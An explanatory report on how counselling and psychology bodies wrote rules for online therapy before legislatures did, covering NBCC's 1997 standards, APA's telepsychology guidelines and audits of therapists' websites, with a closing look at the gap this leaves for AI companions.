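# How Psychology, Counselling and Coaching Bodies Governed Online Practice Before the Law Did, and What It Means for AI Companions

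## What rules can bind someone who offers help online?

Online therapy is therapy or counselling that a human practitioner gives by e-mail, chat, phone or video. Telephone therapy came first, and the internet versions spread in the second half of the 1990s. *E-Therapy* (Manhal-Baugus, 2001) cites counts of 12 mental health sites in 1996 and more than 250 sites and 400 online therapists about four years later. Most of these therapists worked by e-mail and charged roughly $15 to $50 per reply.

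Professional bodies, the membership associations and credentialing organisations that write rules for their own practitioners, began work on rules for online practice in the mid-1990s. Legislatures were slower. In *Licensure Update*, a US government brief on medical care at a distance, Kumekawa (1999) found that state laws on practice across state lines had "not kept pace" with what doctors and patients were already doing. Chatbots and other AI products now offer company, coaching and advice on personal troubles, often with no practitioner involved, which again raises the question of who can hold the provider to a rule.

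### Four sources of rules

The rules come from licensing law, a professional body's enforceable standards, its guidelines, and general law. They differ in whom they cover and in the maximum penalty for breaking them.

A licensing law reserves an activity or a title for people who hold a licence. In the United States, states do most of the licensing. The Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's power to license doctors in 1889, and state boards now license most health professions. These boards are statutory regulators, bodies with legal power to stop a person or firm from practising.

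How much a licensing law achieves depends on whether it protects an activity or only a title, a distinction made in the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022). A full licence reserves both the work and the title for people who hold it. State certification reserves only the title, so someone who loses the certificate can keep seeing the same clients under another title. A credential's name is not a reliable sign of which kind it is. American "certified nurse aides", for example, need their certificate to do certain work in nursing homes, so it functions as a licence.

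Other jurisdictions differ in whether they restrict the professional title, the work, or both. TherapyRoute's *Protected Professional Titles Worldwide* gives France as the clearest case of title protection. A person there may work with psychological methods as long as they don't use the title *psychologue*. Germany restricts both the psychotherapist's title and the work. Ontario allows only named professions to perform a defined clinical act.

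Licensing law applies to people with and without a licence. A board can discipline licence holders for how they practise, and they can lose their livelihood. People without a licence can be prosecuted if they do work or use a title reserved for licence holders. The American Psychological Association's *Telehealth 50-State Review* (2010) shows that penalties for practising psychology without a licence varied widely by state. Alabama allowed only a fine of $100 to $500. Connecticut allowed up to five years in prison, and Colorado made a repeat offence a felony with at least a year's imprisonment.

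A professional body's standard is enforceable if a member who breaks it can lose their membership or credential. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (1997), the code in force in 1998, separates such standards from its general principles, which are aspirations. The association can reprimand or censure a member who breaks the "enforceable rules", end their membership, or refer the matter to another body. It cannot revoke a licence, and a client who wants money has to negotiate, go to an administrative body or sue.

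State boards and courts may apply the code to psychologists who are not members of the body that wrote it. One of its standards bore directly on early internet practice. It required psychologists working in emerging areas that lacked recognised training to take "reasonable steps" to ensure competent work and to protect clients from harm. That duty was enforceable in 1998, but the standard contained no guidance on what a reasonable step could be when working by e-mail.

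A guideline is a recommendation that a professional body makes to its members without punishing those who ignore it. If a client sues, however, a lawyer may offer the guideline as evidence of what careful practitioners do. A document's title does not settle whether it is binding. In 1997 the National Board for Certified Counselors, a private American certifier of counsellors, published "standards" for online counselling and described them as voluntary (*NBCC NewsNotes*, 1997).

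General law applies to everyone, including companies. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims, such as an invented degree, and an agency can order the seller to stop and sometimes to pay. Privacy law limits what a business may do with personal information, although in 1998 the United States had no general federal privacy rule for health records. Negligence law lets a client recover damages by proving that the practitioner owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused harm.

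A practitioner can owe that duty without meeting the client in person. The LSU Law Center's *Traditional Electronic Physician–Patient Relationships* points out that patients had long telephoned their doctors for advice, and that the law had developed criteria for when a remote doctor takes on a patient. For therapists, Midkiff and Wyatt (2008) noted in *Ethical Issues in the Provision of Online Mental Health Services (E-Therapy)* that several courts had found a professional relationship where a person paid a fee for advice or where therapist and client had communicated repeatedly. Paid e-mail therapy would usually involve both.

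### A client by e-mail in 1998

Suppose a counsellor in one American state treats a client in another by e-mail in 1998, for a fee, and the treatment goes badly. Who could act against the counsellor depends on the counsellor's credentials and on what each state's law protects.

| Who might act | Counsellor has a home-state licence | Counsellor has only a private certificate | Counsellor has neither |
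|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities in the counsellor's state | Can suspend or revoke the licence | Can pursue unlicensed practice if the state reserves the activity, or misuse of a title if it reserves only that | Same as for the certificate holder |
| Authorities in the client's state | Can pursue unlicensed practice if the state reserves the activity and places the session where the client is | Same | Same |
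| Certifying body | No power, unless the counsellor also holds its certificate | Can withdraw the certificate | No power |
| The client, in court | Can sue for negligence | Same | Same, if the client can find the counsellor |

Licensed counsellors had the most to lose, because the board that licensed them could end their careers. Its authority came with the licence, so it applied wherever the client lived.

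It was not unusual for a counsellor to have a certificate but no licence. When the National Board for Certified Counselors listed state counsellor laws in September 1997, the list covered 43 states, the District of Columbia and Guam. Alaska, Hawaii, Minnesota, Nevada, New York and Pennsylvania had no such law, and California had only a registry of career counsellors. A counsellor in Pittsburgh could therefore hold a national certificate but no state counselling licence, because Pennsylvania did not offer one. If the certifier withdrew the certificate, the counsellor could keep working, as long as they avoided work the state reserved for psychologists or doctors. The figure of 43 somewhat overstates licensing coverage, because the list included certification laws as well as licensing laws.

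Someone with neither a licence nor a certification had nothing for a board or certifier to revoke. They could still be prosecuted or sued, but only if someone could find them. The certifier's task force on online counselling had found sites whose operators were anonymous or had fraudulent credentials.

The client's state could in principle pursue all three counsellors if its law reserved the activity for licensed practitioners, but enforcing that law across state lines was harder. California required anyone who gave online therapy to its residents to hold a California licence, but Midkiff and Wyatt could not see how its authorities would impose sanctions on a therapist in New York or West Virginia. Manhal-Baugus reported in 2001 that nobody had yet brought a lawsuit over e-therapy in any state, and thought that the legal system could probably do nothing for a client with a complaint. That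 seems too pessimistic where the counsellor held a licence, because the client could still complain to the licensing board in the counsellor's home state. For the other two counsellors, it was probably close to the truth.

Many states also let out-of-state practitioners work there for a short time. In the American Psychological Association's 2010 review, the limit for visiting psychologists ranged from six days a year in Delaware to 90 in Hawaii, where the visitor had to petition the board first. Alaska allowed 30 days, once in a psychologist's lifetime. Limits like these suit a practitioner who travels, but they are hard to apply to a dozen e-mails spread over a winter.

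### What licensing law left open

Online therapy was already subject to law in this period. Licensed practitioners who worked online kept their licence and the duties attached to it. Motavalli (1997), in *Is Psychotherapy On The Net Legal?*, asked whether psychologists who treated people over the internet in states where they had no licence were breaking the law.

A law that reserves psychotherapy for licensed practitioners and names no medium is naturally read as covering psychotherapy by letter, phone or e-mail. Part of the confusion comes from statements such as Manhal-Baugus's that licensing laws in most areas restrict "the practice of psychotherapy, not e-therapy", because a statute can leave the internet unmentioned without exempting it. The American Psychological Association's review found that as late as 2010 Alaska, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois had no telehealth provision for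 psychologists, though all four had penalties for practising without a licence. Some online therapists called their service coaching, advice or education, but Manhal-Baugus warned that this gave no blanket protection in the United States, where courts look to what the client could reasonably expect.

The law had not settled where a remote session takes place. In 1997 the National Board for Certified Counselors told counsellors that "no definitive answers" were known on whether it happened at their own location or the client's. Some writers compared the online client to an interstate driver who is treated after a crash. A doctor who prescribes ten days of antibiotics to that driver does not need a licence in every state the patient then drives through. Midkiff and Wyatt accepted this point but rejected the idea that no state's standards applied online.

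The Federation of State Medical Boards had already proposed a model act in 1996 that placed medical practice where the patient is, so that the patient's state could use its full resources to protect them. Kumekawa counted about 11 states that had introduced or passed laws on cross-state practice by doctors as of January 1997, and about 20 that had restrictive ones by May 1999. These laws did not cover counsellors or psychologists. Florida's psychology board took until 2006 to issue an opinion that therapy at a distance required a Florida licence.

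If therapy were held to happen where the therapist is, a therapist licensed in any one state could treat clients in every state, as the blog Psychotherapy Notes observes, however much the states' requirements differed. The client's location has since become the usual test. In California, according to CAMFT, an association of marriage and family therapists, providers must now ask for and record the address where the client is at the start of each telehealth session.

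Licensing law also contained little on what competent remote care involves. A counsellor could not look up in a statute how to check that a client was an adult, or whom to call when a client in another state wrote about suicide. Legal duties to report child abuse did exist, but they varied by state, which again raised the question of location. A professional body could answer the practical questions, but it had no power to decide whose law governed a session and could only tell its members to check.

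### Fields without a licensing law

Some kinds of help have no licensing law, online or in person. Coaching is the main example, since nearly everywhere anyone may coach and call themselves a coach. Much the same is true of counselling and psychotherapy in Britain, which TherapyRoute's *Global Regulatory Guide for Counselling and Marriage & Family Therapy Professions* lists under "voluntary regulation". A public authority checks the organisations that run some British registers, but practitioners don't have to join one. In an unlicensed field, a practitioner who belongs to no professional body is bound only by general law.

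That gives businesses a reason to prefer a label that doesn't require a licence. CAMFT describes internet counselling companies that state in their terms of use that the service is not therapy but "coaching or consultation". This wording changes little for a therapist with a California licence who works through such a company. If the work is therapy and the client is in another state, that state's licensing requirements still matter.

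AI products are mostly in the same position as coaching, except those that recent statutes cover. An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for a continuing personal or emotional relationship. An AI coach is software that conducts coaching conversations without a human coach. An agent also takes actions for a user, such as sending messages or making bookings, so its mistakes can affect people outside the conversation. None of these can hold a counsellor's licence or join a professional body, so no such body can expel them. General law applies to the company that sells the product, and a licensing law may also apply if the company offers a service reserved for licence holders.

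## What did professional bodies do when therapy moved online?

In 1995 the National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC), a private American certifier, set up a task force to study counselling over the internet, which it called WebCounseling. Martha Ainsworth, a specialist in online communication who began tracking the field that autumn, could find only twelve therapists practising on the web, according to her history of e-therapy.

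The task force put more than 20 people with relevant expertise on an e-mail list and reviewed existing sites. Some sites only advertised a counsellor's office practice and others supplied information, but a number claimed to treat people. Anonymous operators and false credentials were the obvious problem. NBCC thought qualified counsellors posed a harder one, because they had earned their credentials through face-to-face work and nobody knew whether that training was relevant to a client they could not see.

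John Bloom, who chaired the task force, wrote that some professionals disliked the idea but that "no one could stop" people from opening online practices and soliciting clients from all over the world. This helps explain why NBCC adopted standards in 1997 for a practice that it said it "does not advocate". It hoped to reduce the danger to counsellors and clients who were going ahead anyway.

### The 13 standards of 1997

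NBCC supplemented its general code of ethics with 13 standards that covered only matters specific to the internet. Several dealt with delay and misunderstanding. Counsellors had to tell clients how often they checked their e-mail, whether they kept copies of sessions and for how long, and what to do if the technology failed. They also had to explain how to cope without facial expressions or tone of voice. NBCC suggested that a reader confused by the last message say so and ask what it meant.

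Counsellors were to use encryption "whenever possible". Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. Counsellors who did not offer it had to warn clients that other people might monitor the messages. A counsellor could therefore send ordinary e-mail and still comply, as long as the warning was clear.

When either party's identity was hard to verify, counsellors had to guard against impostors, for example by using code words, numbers or graphics. A code word can show that the person writing today is the one who wrote last week, but not that they gave their real name in the first message or are an adult. Counsellors had to verify the identity of a parent who consented to a child's counselling, but none of the 13 standards required them to find out whether a client was a child. The National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC) added that duty in a later revision,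 *The Practice of Internet Counseling*.

The most demanding standard concerned emergencies. Counsellors had to obtain the name of at least one "Counselor-On-Call" in the client's region, either from NBCC and its affiliate or from the client's licensing board. They had to ask whether that person was willing to help, and give the client local crisis numbers in case the colleague was unavailable. This depended on the client giving a true location and on there being someone to ask. In Pennsylvania, which had no counsellor licensing law in 1997, only NBCC could have supplied a name. Finding a contact was harder still for clients abroad. David Sommers, whom Ainsworth considers the main pioneer of continuing online therapy, worked with more than 300 people between 1995 and 1998, in places as far apart as the Arctic Circle and Kuwait. NBCC would probably have struggled to suggest a counsellor in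 Kuwait.

Two further standards governed what counsellors put on their websites. Counsellors had to link to the relevant certification bodies and licensing boards, so that clients could check their credentials, and to name the problems they considered unsuitable for online work. NBCC's examples included sexual abuse as the main issue, violent relationships, eating disorders and psychiatric disorders that distort a person's sense of reality. NBCC admitted that no conclusive research supported the list, and it left the choice to each counsellor. These standards were among the easiest for researchers to audit later, because anyone could visit a site and look for the links and the list.

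Although the standards were called "voluntary", their legal status was not entirely clear. Each one described what counsellors "shall" do, and the introduction explained how to review "WebCounseling ethics cases", which implies that NBCC expected to hear complaints. A breach might therefore have had consequences for NBCC's own certificate holders. Counsellors without the certificate could say on their websites that they followed the standards, though they needed written permission to reprint them in full. NBCC described no procedure for checking these claims.

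### An attempt at common standards

NBCC then tried to bring in the other professions. On 9 January 1998 it convened 21 representatives of mental health associations, along with people from federal agencies, at a forum in Bethesda, Maryland. They agreed to work on interim "core standards" for every kind of mental health practitioner and on a survey of those already working online. National Board for Certified Counselors' *The National Certified Counselor* (1998) printed the version that NBCC's directors adopted for their own certificate holders. That version drew on principles from a meeting of health professions that the American nurses' association had hosted in May 1997.

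Much of the text set general rules for practitioners, who had to obtain informed consent, document each encounter and identify sources of referral near the client. They could not use the internet to offer services they had no authority to offer in person. Other clauses set out work for the professions, which were to develop guidelines from evidence where it existed and press for government-supported research. Each profession also had to find its own way to ensure that members were competent online.

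The licensing clause exceeded NBCC's authority. It stated that using the internet "does not require additional licensure" and added that "special care should be taken to avoid licensing jurisdiction, both national and global". The second part may have been a clumsy warning against breaking another jurisdiction's law, but read literally, it advised counsellors to avoid coming under regulators' authority. NBCC had also admitted a few months earlier that the location of an online session was an open question, which was hard to reconcile with its claim that no further licence was needed.

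NBCC used the survey to try to find out what practitioners were doing. It asked whether they encrypted messages, named a backup counsellor near the client, worked under supervision or had found an insurer that knowingly covered online work. Respondents could remain anonymous. One box was for people who practised without any credential, either because their state issued none in their field or because they were not eligible.

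### New codes and old ones

Two other organisations followed NBCC in writing rules for the internet. The American Counseling Association, a membership body of about 55,000, approved its *Ethical Standards for Internet On-line Counseling* in 1999. In Manhal-Baugus's summary, these were stricter than NBCC's in several places. Counsellors had to verify the client's identity and tell clients which counsellors could see their information. They could pass confidential material to a third party only if the client consented and both ends of the transfer were secure. They also had to use an intake procedure to establish whether online counselling suited the client, and each client had to have an individual plan.

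Clients had to sign a waiver accepting that internet transmission might breach their confidentiality. Such a waiver informs the client, but it also protects the counsellor if something leaks. The association intended its standards for use only alongside its general code of ethics, so they added to a counsellor's existing duties rather than replacing them.

The International Society for Mental Health Online, a non-profit formed in 1997, existed to promote online work. Ainsworth describes it as the unofficial professional organisation for online therapists, with a discussion forum and a group that studied clinical cases. Under its short set of principles from 2000, therapists should obtain informed consent, follow the same procedures online as they would in person, and arrange for emergencies, including local backup. The society aimed to encourage good practice among people who had already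 chosen to work online, but it did not control entry to any profession.

The American Psychological Association (APA) applied its existing ethics code to online services instead of writing a separate one. In 1997 its Ethics Committee issued a statement on services by telephone, teleconferencing and internet, which CEUnits, a vendor of professional courses, now lists as superseded. The committee said that the code did not prohibit such services and that it would consider complaints case by case under the general standards. When the APA next revised the code, in 2002, it explicitly included psychologists' professional work "in person, postal, telephone, Internet, and other electronic transmissions".

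The 2002 code, in force from June 2003, contained only a few duties about technology. Psychologists had to undertake relevant training, supervision or study before using a technology new to them, and those who offered services electronically had to tell clients about the risks to privacy. The older duty to take "reasonable steps" in emerging areas remained. APA defined "reasonable" as the prevailing judgment of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances. That test is usable in an established field, but in 2003 rather few psychologists treated people by e-mail, so their own habits would have set the standard for judging them.

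NBCC and the counselling association told practitioners what to do about a lost connection or an unidentified client, and clients could check a counsellor's website against the rules. But detailed rules went out of date, and NBCC warned from the start that it would need to review its standards frequently. APA's general standards were enforceable and needed no rewriting when video replaced e-mail, but they gave psychologists no guidance on whom to call when a distant client stopped replying.

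### A private check on credentials

None of these organisations could do much about a therapist who belonged to no professional body. Ainsworth, who was not a therapist but had been a client of online therapy, tried to protect clients by telling them whom to trust. Ainsworth ran the website Metanoia without payment, offering a free guide to online therapy and a directory of practitioners that listed their credentials, fees and services. Ainsworth's *Is this online therapist for real?* gave consumers the site's basic advice, which was never to contact a therapist without knowing something about the person's identity and credentials. It said a responsible therapist would readily give a full name, a physical location and an office telephone number.

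Ainsworth verified some listed therapists personally. For about two years there was also a more extensive credential-checking service, run jointly with John Grohol, a psychologist who was then director of the website Mental Health Net. Practitioners who raised doubts went on a separate list, Ainsworth, in *Online counseling sites to be cautious about*. One version had four entries:

- a site that gave neither the name nor the credentials of its therapist;
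- a site whose operator claimed to be a psychologist, although the licensing board in Washington State confirmed that the person had no psychologist's licence there (the photograph, Ainsworth added, was of somebody else);
- a sexology advice service that did not reveal in advance who would answer;
- a hypnotherapist who had studied hypnotherapy but showed no sign of training in psychotherapy.

The second case may be an offence under a law protecting professional titles. The hypnotherapist may have broken no rule, and a professional body could have heard a complaint only about a member. A private directory could list anyone with a website and apply whatever test its owner thought sensible. Its only sanction was publicity, which influenced clients who read the directory before they paid.

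Ainsworth reports that Metanoia's May 1999 survey drew 619 responses, 452 of them from people who had tried online therapy. Of those 452, 416 said it had helped, but this is weak evidence because visitors to the consumer guide chose whether to answer. The share of newcomers is more informative. About two-thirds of these clients (307) had never been in therapy before, so they had no earlier therapist to compare with the one they found online, which would have made an impostor harder to spot.

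The field soon became too large for one volunteer. Ainsworth's *Information for Journalists* estimates that the number of independent sites rose from 12 in November 1995 to 52 a year later and 300 by April 2001, when three online clinics had another 500 therapists between them. (Manhal-Baugus, citing Ainsworth, had dated the figure of 12 to 1996.) Ainsworth took a demanding new job in 2000 and eventually stopped maintaining the site regularly. Another weakness was that the main private critic of online therapists also helped to lead their society. Ainsworth described the site as the only independent consumer watchdog in the field, but was a founding board member of the International Society for Mental Health Online and its president in 2002. These roles did not make the checks unreliable.

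### From internet codes to telepsychology guidelines

NBCC kept revising its rules, which became firmer. *The Practice of Internet Counseling* had 14 standards. Counsellor and client now had to choose the local professional together, and NBCC added duties on access, such as making websites usable for clients with disabilities. On the question of location, NBCC had previously admitted that nobody knew the answer. It now told counsellors to review the codes of both their own and the client's jurisdictions, since state rules and opinions varied. It also dropped the requirement to list problems unsuitable for online counselling.

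In July 2012 the National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC) replaced that version with its *Policy Regarding the Provision of Distance Professional Services*. It contained 20 rules stating what certified counsellors "shall" do, and NBCC no longer called them voluntary. Counsellors had previously been told to use encryption "whenever possible", but now had to encrypt all therapeutic digital communication. They had to verify the client's identity at every contact, for which NBCC still suggested code words. They also had to screen each client for suitability and record the result. This partly restored what the previous revision had removed, but as a judgment about the individual client. Counsellors had to keep copies of every written exchange, including messages about appointments, and hold their records for at least five years.

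APA acted later, and its guidance was less binding. It adopted its first *Guidelines for the Practice of Telepsychology* on 31 July 2013, 16 years after the Ethics Committee's statement. The ten-member drafting group had four members from APA, four from the association of state and provincial psychology boards, and two from the insurance trust that covers many psychologists. Because regulators and insurers helped to write the guidelines, psychologists had a practical reason to take them seriously. Even so, the American Psychological Association (2013) stated that the guidelines were not mandatory and did not take precedence over a psychologist's own judgment.

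The 2013 guidelines were due to expire after ten years, and by then the Covid-19 pandemic had turned remote therapy from a specialism into ordinary practice. The American Psychological Association's *APA Guidelines for the Practice of Telepsychology* (2024) cites a 2023 survey in which two-thirds of psychologists still offered some remote services and another 21 per cent worked only remotely. APA's council approved this revision in August 2024. It has 11 guidelines, including separate ones for emergencies and documentation, and lists 16 topics that a psychologist might cover when obtaining consent, from the limits of confidentiality to who pays when a session is cut short. APA had also changed its view of the evidence. In the 1990s nobody could say whether it mattered that the psychologist couldn't see the client, but the 2024 guidelines report no consistent evidence that remote contact generally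 worsens outcomes, except in particular tasks such as screening for substance use.

Other countries produced similar documents. In a 2017 survey, 47 per cent of Canadian psychologists used technology to deliver care, but only 8 per cent used it without also seeing the client in person. The pandemic moved most of them online, and the Canadian Psychological Association (CPA) issued interim ethical guidelines in 2020. Before writing the fuller *CPA Guidelines on Telepsychology*, Church, Ford and colleagues (2023) reviewed 17 provincial, national and international texts. These included the Australian Psychological Society's guidance on telehealth for rural and remote patients and the British Psychological Society's pandemic guidance for psychologists in England's public health service. The national ethics code and regulators' requirements take precedence if the guidelines appear to conflict with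 them.

In 1997, NBCC proposed using a code word to detect impostors. The Canadian guidelines by Church and colleagues suggest that psychologist and client agree on one for a different purpose, so that the client can signal that somebody has come into the room.

### Four problems, 1997 to 2024

The two American bodies returned to the same practical problems over 27 years. The entries for 2013 and 2024 are recommendations.

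| Problem | NBCC, 1997 | APA, 2013 | APA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Obtain the name of a counsellor on call in the client's region; supply local crisis numbers | Make reasonable efforts to learn what emergency help exists near the client; plan for gaps | Record the client's location, telephone number and an emergency contact; have a plan for sending local help |
| Identity | Use code words, numbers or graphics if identity is hard to verify; verify the adult who consents for a minor | Consider having an assistant on site during remote testing, partly to verify who the client is | Treat authentication as important in all remote services, especially testing; document it |
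| Security | Encrypt whenever possible; otherwise warn the client | Take reasonable steps to protect client data from unintended access or disclosure | Use encryption and strong login controls; sign agreements with technology vendors; notify clients of a breach |
| Jurisdiction | Review the relevant laws; no settled answer on where the session takes place | Know and comply with the law across state and national borders | Check the law in both places; hold both licences or use an interstate compact, temporary permission or registry |

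For emergencies, APA relied less on one local colleague and more on information the psychologist could collect before the first session, such as the client's address and local police department. This did not require a stranger to agree to be on call. Under the 2024 revision, if a client will not give these details, psychologists should document the refusal and consider "whether they may offer services safely". That makes it hard to treat a client who wants to remain anonymous, although anonymity was one of the attractions of early online help. The Samaritans, a British charity whose trained volunteers have answered e-mail from suicidal people since 1994, kept their service anonymous. According to Ainsworth, they replied to 64,000 people in 2001, far more than any online therapist could have treated.

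Professional bodies did the least new thinking about how to verify a client's identity. Video probably made the problem less pressing, since a psychologist who sees the client each week will notice a substitute, but seeing the client does not establish their name or age.

Security concerns changed as companies came to hold more of the data. In 1997 the main worry was that somebody might intercept an e-mail between two people. A psychologist in 2024 may store notes, video and messages with several companies, and APA recommends rereading those companies' data policies periodically because the terms can change. This advice assumes that a practitioner can understand a vendor's contract and leave if it is unsatisfactory. Church and colleagues are a little more realistic, suggesting that psychologists without institutional support consider a legal review of the platform's user agreement.

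Most of the progress on jurisdiction came from outside the professional bodies. APA could recommend an interstate compact in 2024 because states had created one by then. NBCC had no equivalent to recommend in 1997.

### Which of these rules could cost someone a credential?

Only some of the documents were enforceable, and the most detailed were often the least binding. APA's ethics code was enforceable throughout, but its telepsychology guidelines were not. The 2024 version describes them as "aspirational" and "not intended to guide regulatory action". Their recommendations to psychologists use "strive to", "seek to" and "are encouraged to", whereas NBCC's 2012 policy uses "shall" for certified counsellors.

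A psychologist who ignores the guidelines and fails to plan for emergencies could still breach the code's general duties on competence and harm. An ethics committee could use the guidelines to understand what a careful colleague would have done. The California Board of Psychology can also give the guidelines some weight without enforcing them directly. In 2024 it voted to refer licence holders to them in its *Telehealth Best Practice Reference Document*.

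NBCC could enforce its 2012 policy only against its certificate holders, and the American Counseling Association could act only against its members. The International Society for Mental Health Online's principles were recommendations, and the Metanoia checks could damage a practitioner's reputation but could not take away the right to practise. NBCC had more than 29,000 certified counsellors in 1998, but the anonymous operators its task force had found in 1995 were presumably not among them.

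### Help without a practitioner

All of these documents concern a human practitioner who uses technology to reach a client. In 1997, NBCC defined WebCounseling as occurring when counsellor and client are in separate places. Manhal-Baugus limited e-therapy to services from a licensed professional and excluded self-help methods such as public bulletin boards. The revised NBCC standards treat computer-assisted assessment and information systems as aids to counselling delivered by one or two counsellors.

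APA came closest to including self-help when its 2013 guidelines listed self-help websites among the telecommunication technologies they covered. But the guidelines addressed psychologists who used such technologies to deliver their services. A psychologist who assigned a self-help website to a client had to consider whether it suited that client, while a company that offered the same website directly to the public, with no psychologist involved, had no duties under the guidelines. The Canadian definition of telepsychology similarly includes online programmes only where a therapist guides the client through them.

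In 2024 the APA defined telepsychology as the provision of telehealth services "by a psychologist". It recommended applying the same principles to new technologies, including artificial intelligence, but this recommendation too covered only psychologists who adopt them in their practice.

The standards omitted such software even though it was already known. Ainsworth recounts that one of the first public demonstrations of the network that became the internet, in October 1972, was a simulated psychotherapy session between a computer at Stanford and another at UCLA. Professional bodies wrote standards for the people they could admit, train and expel, so they did not specify what a self-help program should do when a user typed that they wanted to die, or who was responsible for checking that it did so.

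## Did practitioners follow the voluntary rules?

Judging by their websites, practitioners mostly did not follow the voluntary rules. Four research teams checked online therapists' sites for statements that a professional code or ethical checklist required or recommended, and all four found gaps. A fifth team applied no code but recorded in detail what sites told prospective clients. Surveys of practitioners add some information on matters that rarely appear on a website, such as training.

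### Four audits, 2003 to 2019

Heinlen, Welfel and colleagues (2003) compared 136 sites with NBCC's standards for WebCounseling and found low compliance. Ainsworth counted 300 independent sites in April 2001, so the team may have examined close to half the field. The standards also suited the services these sites sold. Holmes, Kozlowski and Jernigan reported in *A Pilot Survey of the Integration of Technology into Counseling Practice* that e-mail was the most common medium on the sites, and NBCC had written its rules on delay, encryption and code words largely with written messages in mind.

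At least 46 of the 136 sites, more than a third, disappeared within eight months. Some may only have moved to another address or joined a larger clinic, but a client in the middle of an e-mail exchange could not easily have told the difference. NBCC required counsellors to state how long they would keep copies of sessions, but such a statement is of little use if the site disappears within a year.

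Shaw and Shaw (2006) scored counselling sites on a checklist of "ethical intent". The word "intent" fits, because a website can show what a counsellor professes to do but not what happens in a session. Most of these sites still offered counselling by e-mail. Holmes and colleagues report that 38 per cent offered it alone and another 56 per cent combined it with chat, telephone or video. Hancock, Stark and Kreiner, who later worked on their own audit, cite Shaw and Shaw and a second 2003 paper by Heinlen's group as evidence that many providers did not follow professional guidelines.

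In a master's thesis at the University of Kentucky, *Characteristics and Ethics of E-Therapy Websites with Marriage and Family Therapists*, Gassova (2016) checked 83 sites that offered therapy online or by telephone against the ethical guidelines of the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy. Compliance was "low and uneven". Most sites lacked information on what to do in a crisis, the terms of service, the treatment of minors and therapy across borders. They emphasized the benefits of e-therapy, and some used suggestive or misleading language. Gassova also criticized the field's lack of clear guidelines for e-therapy, so the low compliance may partly reflect a code that was unclear about what therapists should put on a website.

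*Evaluating Telehealth Websites for Information Consistent with APA Guidelines for Telepsychology* (Fiene, Stark and colleagues, 2019) is the most recent of the four audits. The researchers turned APA's 2013 guidelines into a 38-item list and checked 55 websites against it. On average, a site covered 39 per cent of the list, or about 15 items. They called this "disconcerting", because clients need such information to decide whether online treatment suits them. Fiene released the data in June 2019, in *Dataset for Evaluating E-Therapy Websites for Information Consistent with APA Guidelines*, so the audit describes the field before the Covid-19 pandemic.

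The guidelines were voluntary and, according to the text that the California Board of Psychology (2014) circulated, might not fit every clinical situation, so a score of 39 per cent does not mean that sites broke 61 per cent of their obligations. A psychologist who does no remote testing, for example, has no reason to post anything about supervising it. In addition, APA wrote the guidelines for psychologists, whereas Fiene and colleagues describe their sample more broadly as websites offering therapeutic telehealth services.

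The average also doesn't show how much compliance varied between sites. The same 39 per cent could come from 55 sites that each covered about 15 items, or from a minority that covered most items and a majority that covered almost none. A client who knew what to look for could have found a careful therapist by comparing sites in the second case, but would have gained little from doing so in the first.

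### What a client could read in 2005

The fullest item-by-item results come from *Characteristics of E-Therapy Web Sites* (Recupero and Rainey, 2006), a study of what a patient looking for help online would find, rather than a test of compliance. Recupero and Rainey searched Google and Yahoo for "online counseling", "online therapy" and "e-therapy", and went through the pages of results until most were irrelevant. They found 55 sites, which they read between May and September 2005.

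Many of the details they recorded correspond to something NBCC had asked of counsellors in 1997. The comparison below is rough, because the sites belonged to several professions and NBCC had since revised its standards.

| What the site told visitors | Sites out of 55 | Nearest NBCC rule of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Where its providers were licensed | 21 (38.2%) | Link to certification bodies and licensing boards |
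| Limits and risks to the security of client data | 24 (43.6%) | Warn clients if messages are not encrypted |
| That it used encryption | 15 (27.3%) | Encrypt whenever possible |
| At least one kind of client it would not accept | 35 (63.6%) | Name the problems unsuitable for online work |
| The number of a crisis hotline | About a quarter | Give clients local crisis numbers |

Sites did best on exclusions, the one item in the table that also protects the provider. Nearly half (27) turned away people who were suicidal or thought of harming themselves, and 20 excluded people who might harm others. Eight excluded anyone who needed mental health treatment or had a diagnosable disorder, although visitors could find these sites by searching for therapy. Another 20 sites named no exclusions. At most 23 set any condition about age, although NBCC later revised its rules to tell counsellors to find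 out whether a client was a child.

A site may be right to decline to treat a suicidal person by e-mail, provided it tells the person where else to go. Over a third of the sites offered nothing for suicidal visitors, not even a suggestion that they seek help. Somewhat fewer than half gave general advice, such as calling 911 or going to an emergency room. Several linked to crisis services such as the Samaritans. Recupero and Rainey found that all of these links worked, but they did not call the hotline numbers.

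In their privacy statements, twenty sites promised to keep clients' information safe but did not explain how. Two said they might disclose records to business partners. Nine said they could not guarantee privacy online, which Recupero and Rainey thought was the most accurate statement a site could make.

Nearly two-thirds of the sites listed their providers' degrees, but almost a fifth gave no qualifications. Some of the listed qualifications were hardly relevant. One provider had degrees in philosophy and law but no apparent education in psychotherapy. The biography of a "counselor" on another site described successful business ventures. A site with a varied staff also offered a "psychic medium", and a "clinical psychologist" sold herbal and homeopathic remedies alongside therapy.

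Some sites also contradicted themselves. One advertised counselling by "licensed professionals" on subjects that included mental illness and substance abuse, while its disclaimer described the site as for general information only. The disclaimer was presumably meant to limit the owner's liability, but it left clients unsure what they were buying. Recupero and Rainey warned that clients might wrongly assume that the laws and ethical rules for in-person counselling also protected them online.

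### Did qualified practitioners do better?

If the sites of members and certificate holders complied and other sites did not, the rules would have worked for the practitioners they covered, and the low scores would mainly reflect outsiders.

Recupero and Rainey reported totals for all 55 sites and did not separate qualified from unqualified providers. The oddest providers appear to be unqualified, but one of them called himself a "world psychologist" and a "doctor of oriental medicine", and Recupero and Rainey could not rule out that he had trained in both psychology and medicine. Gassova's results are more useful here because all 83 sites involved marriage and family therapists, who belong to an established profession with its own code. Most of the sites still lacked basic information about crises and minors, so belonging to a recognised profession was clearly not enough to produce a compliant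 website.

Gassova found that sites where therapists worked as independent contractors complied significantly better than the sites of individual or group practices. One plausible reason is that a company with many therapists can pay someone to write its terms once, while a therapist in solo practice has to write them between clients. The finding concerns what the companies posted, so it does not show that their therapists handled emergencies any better.

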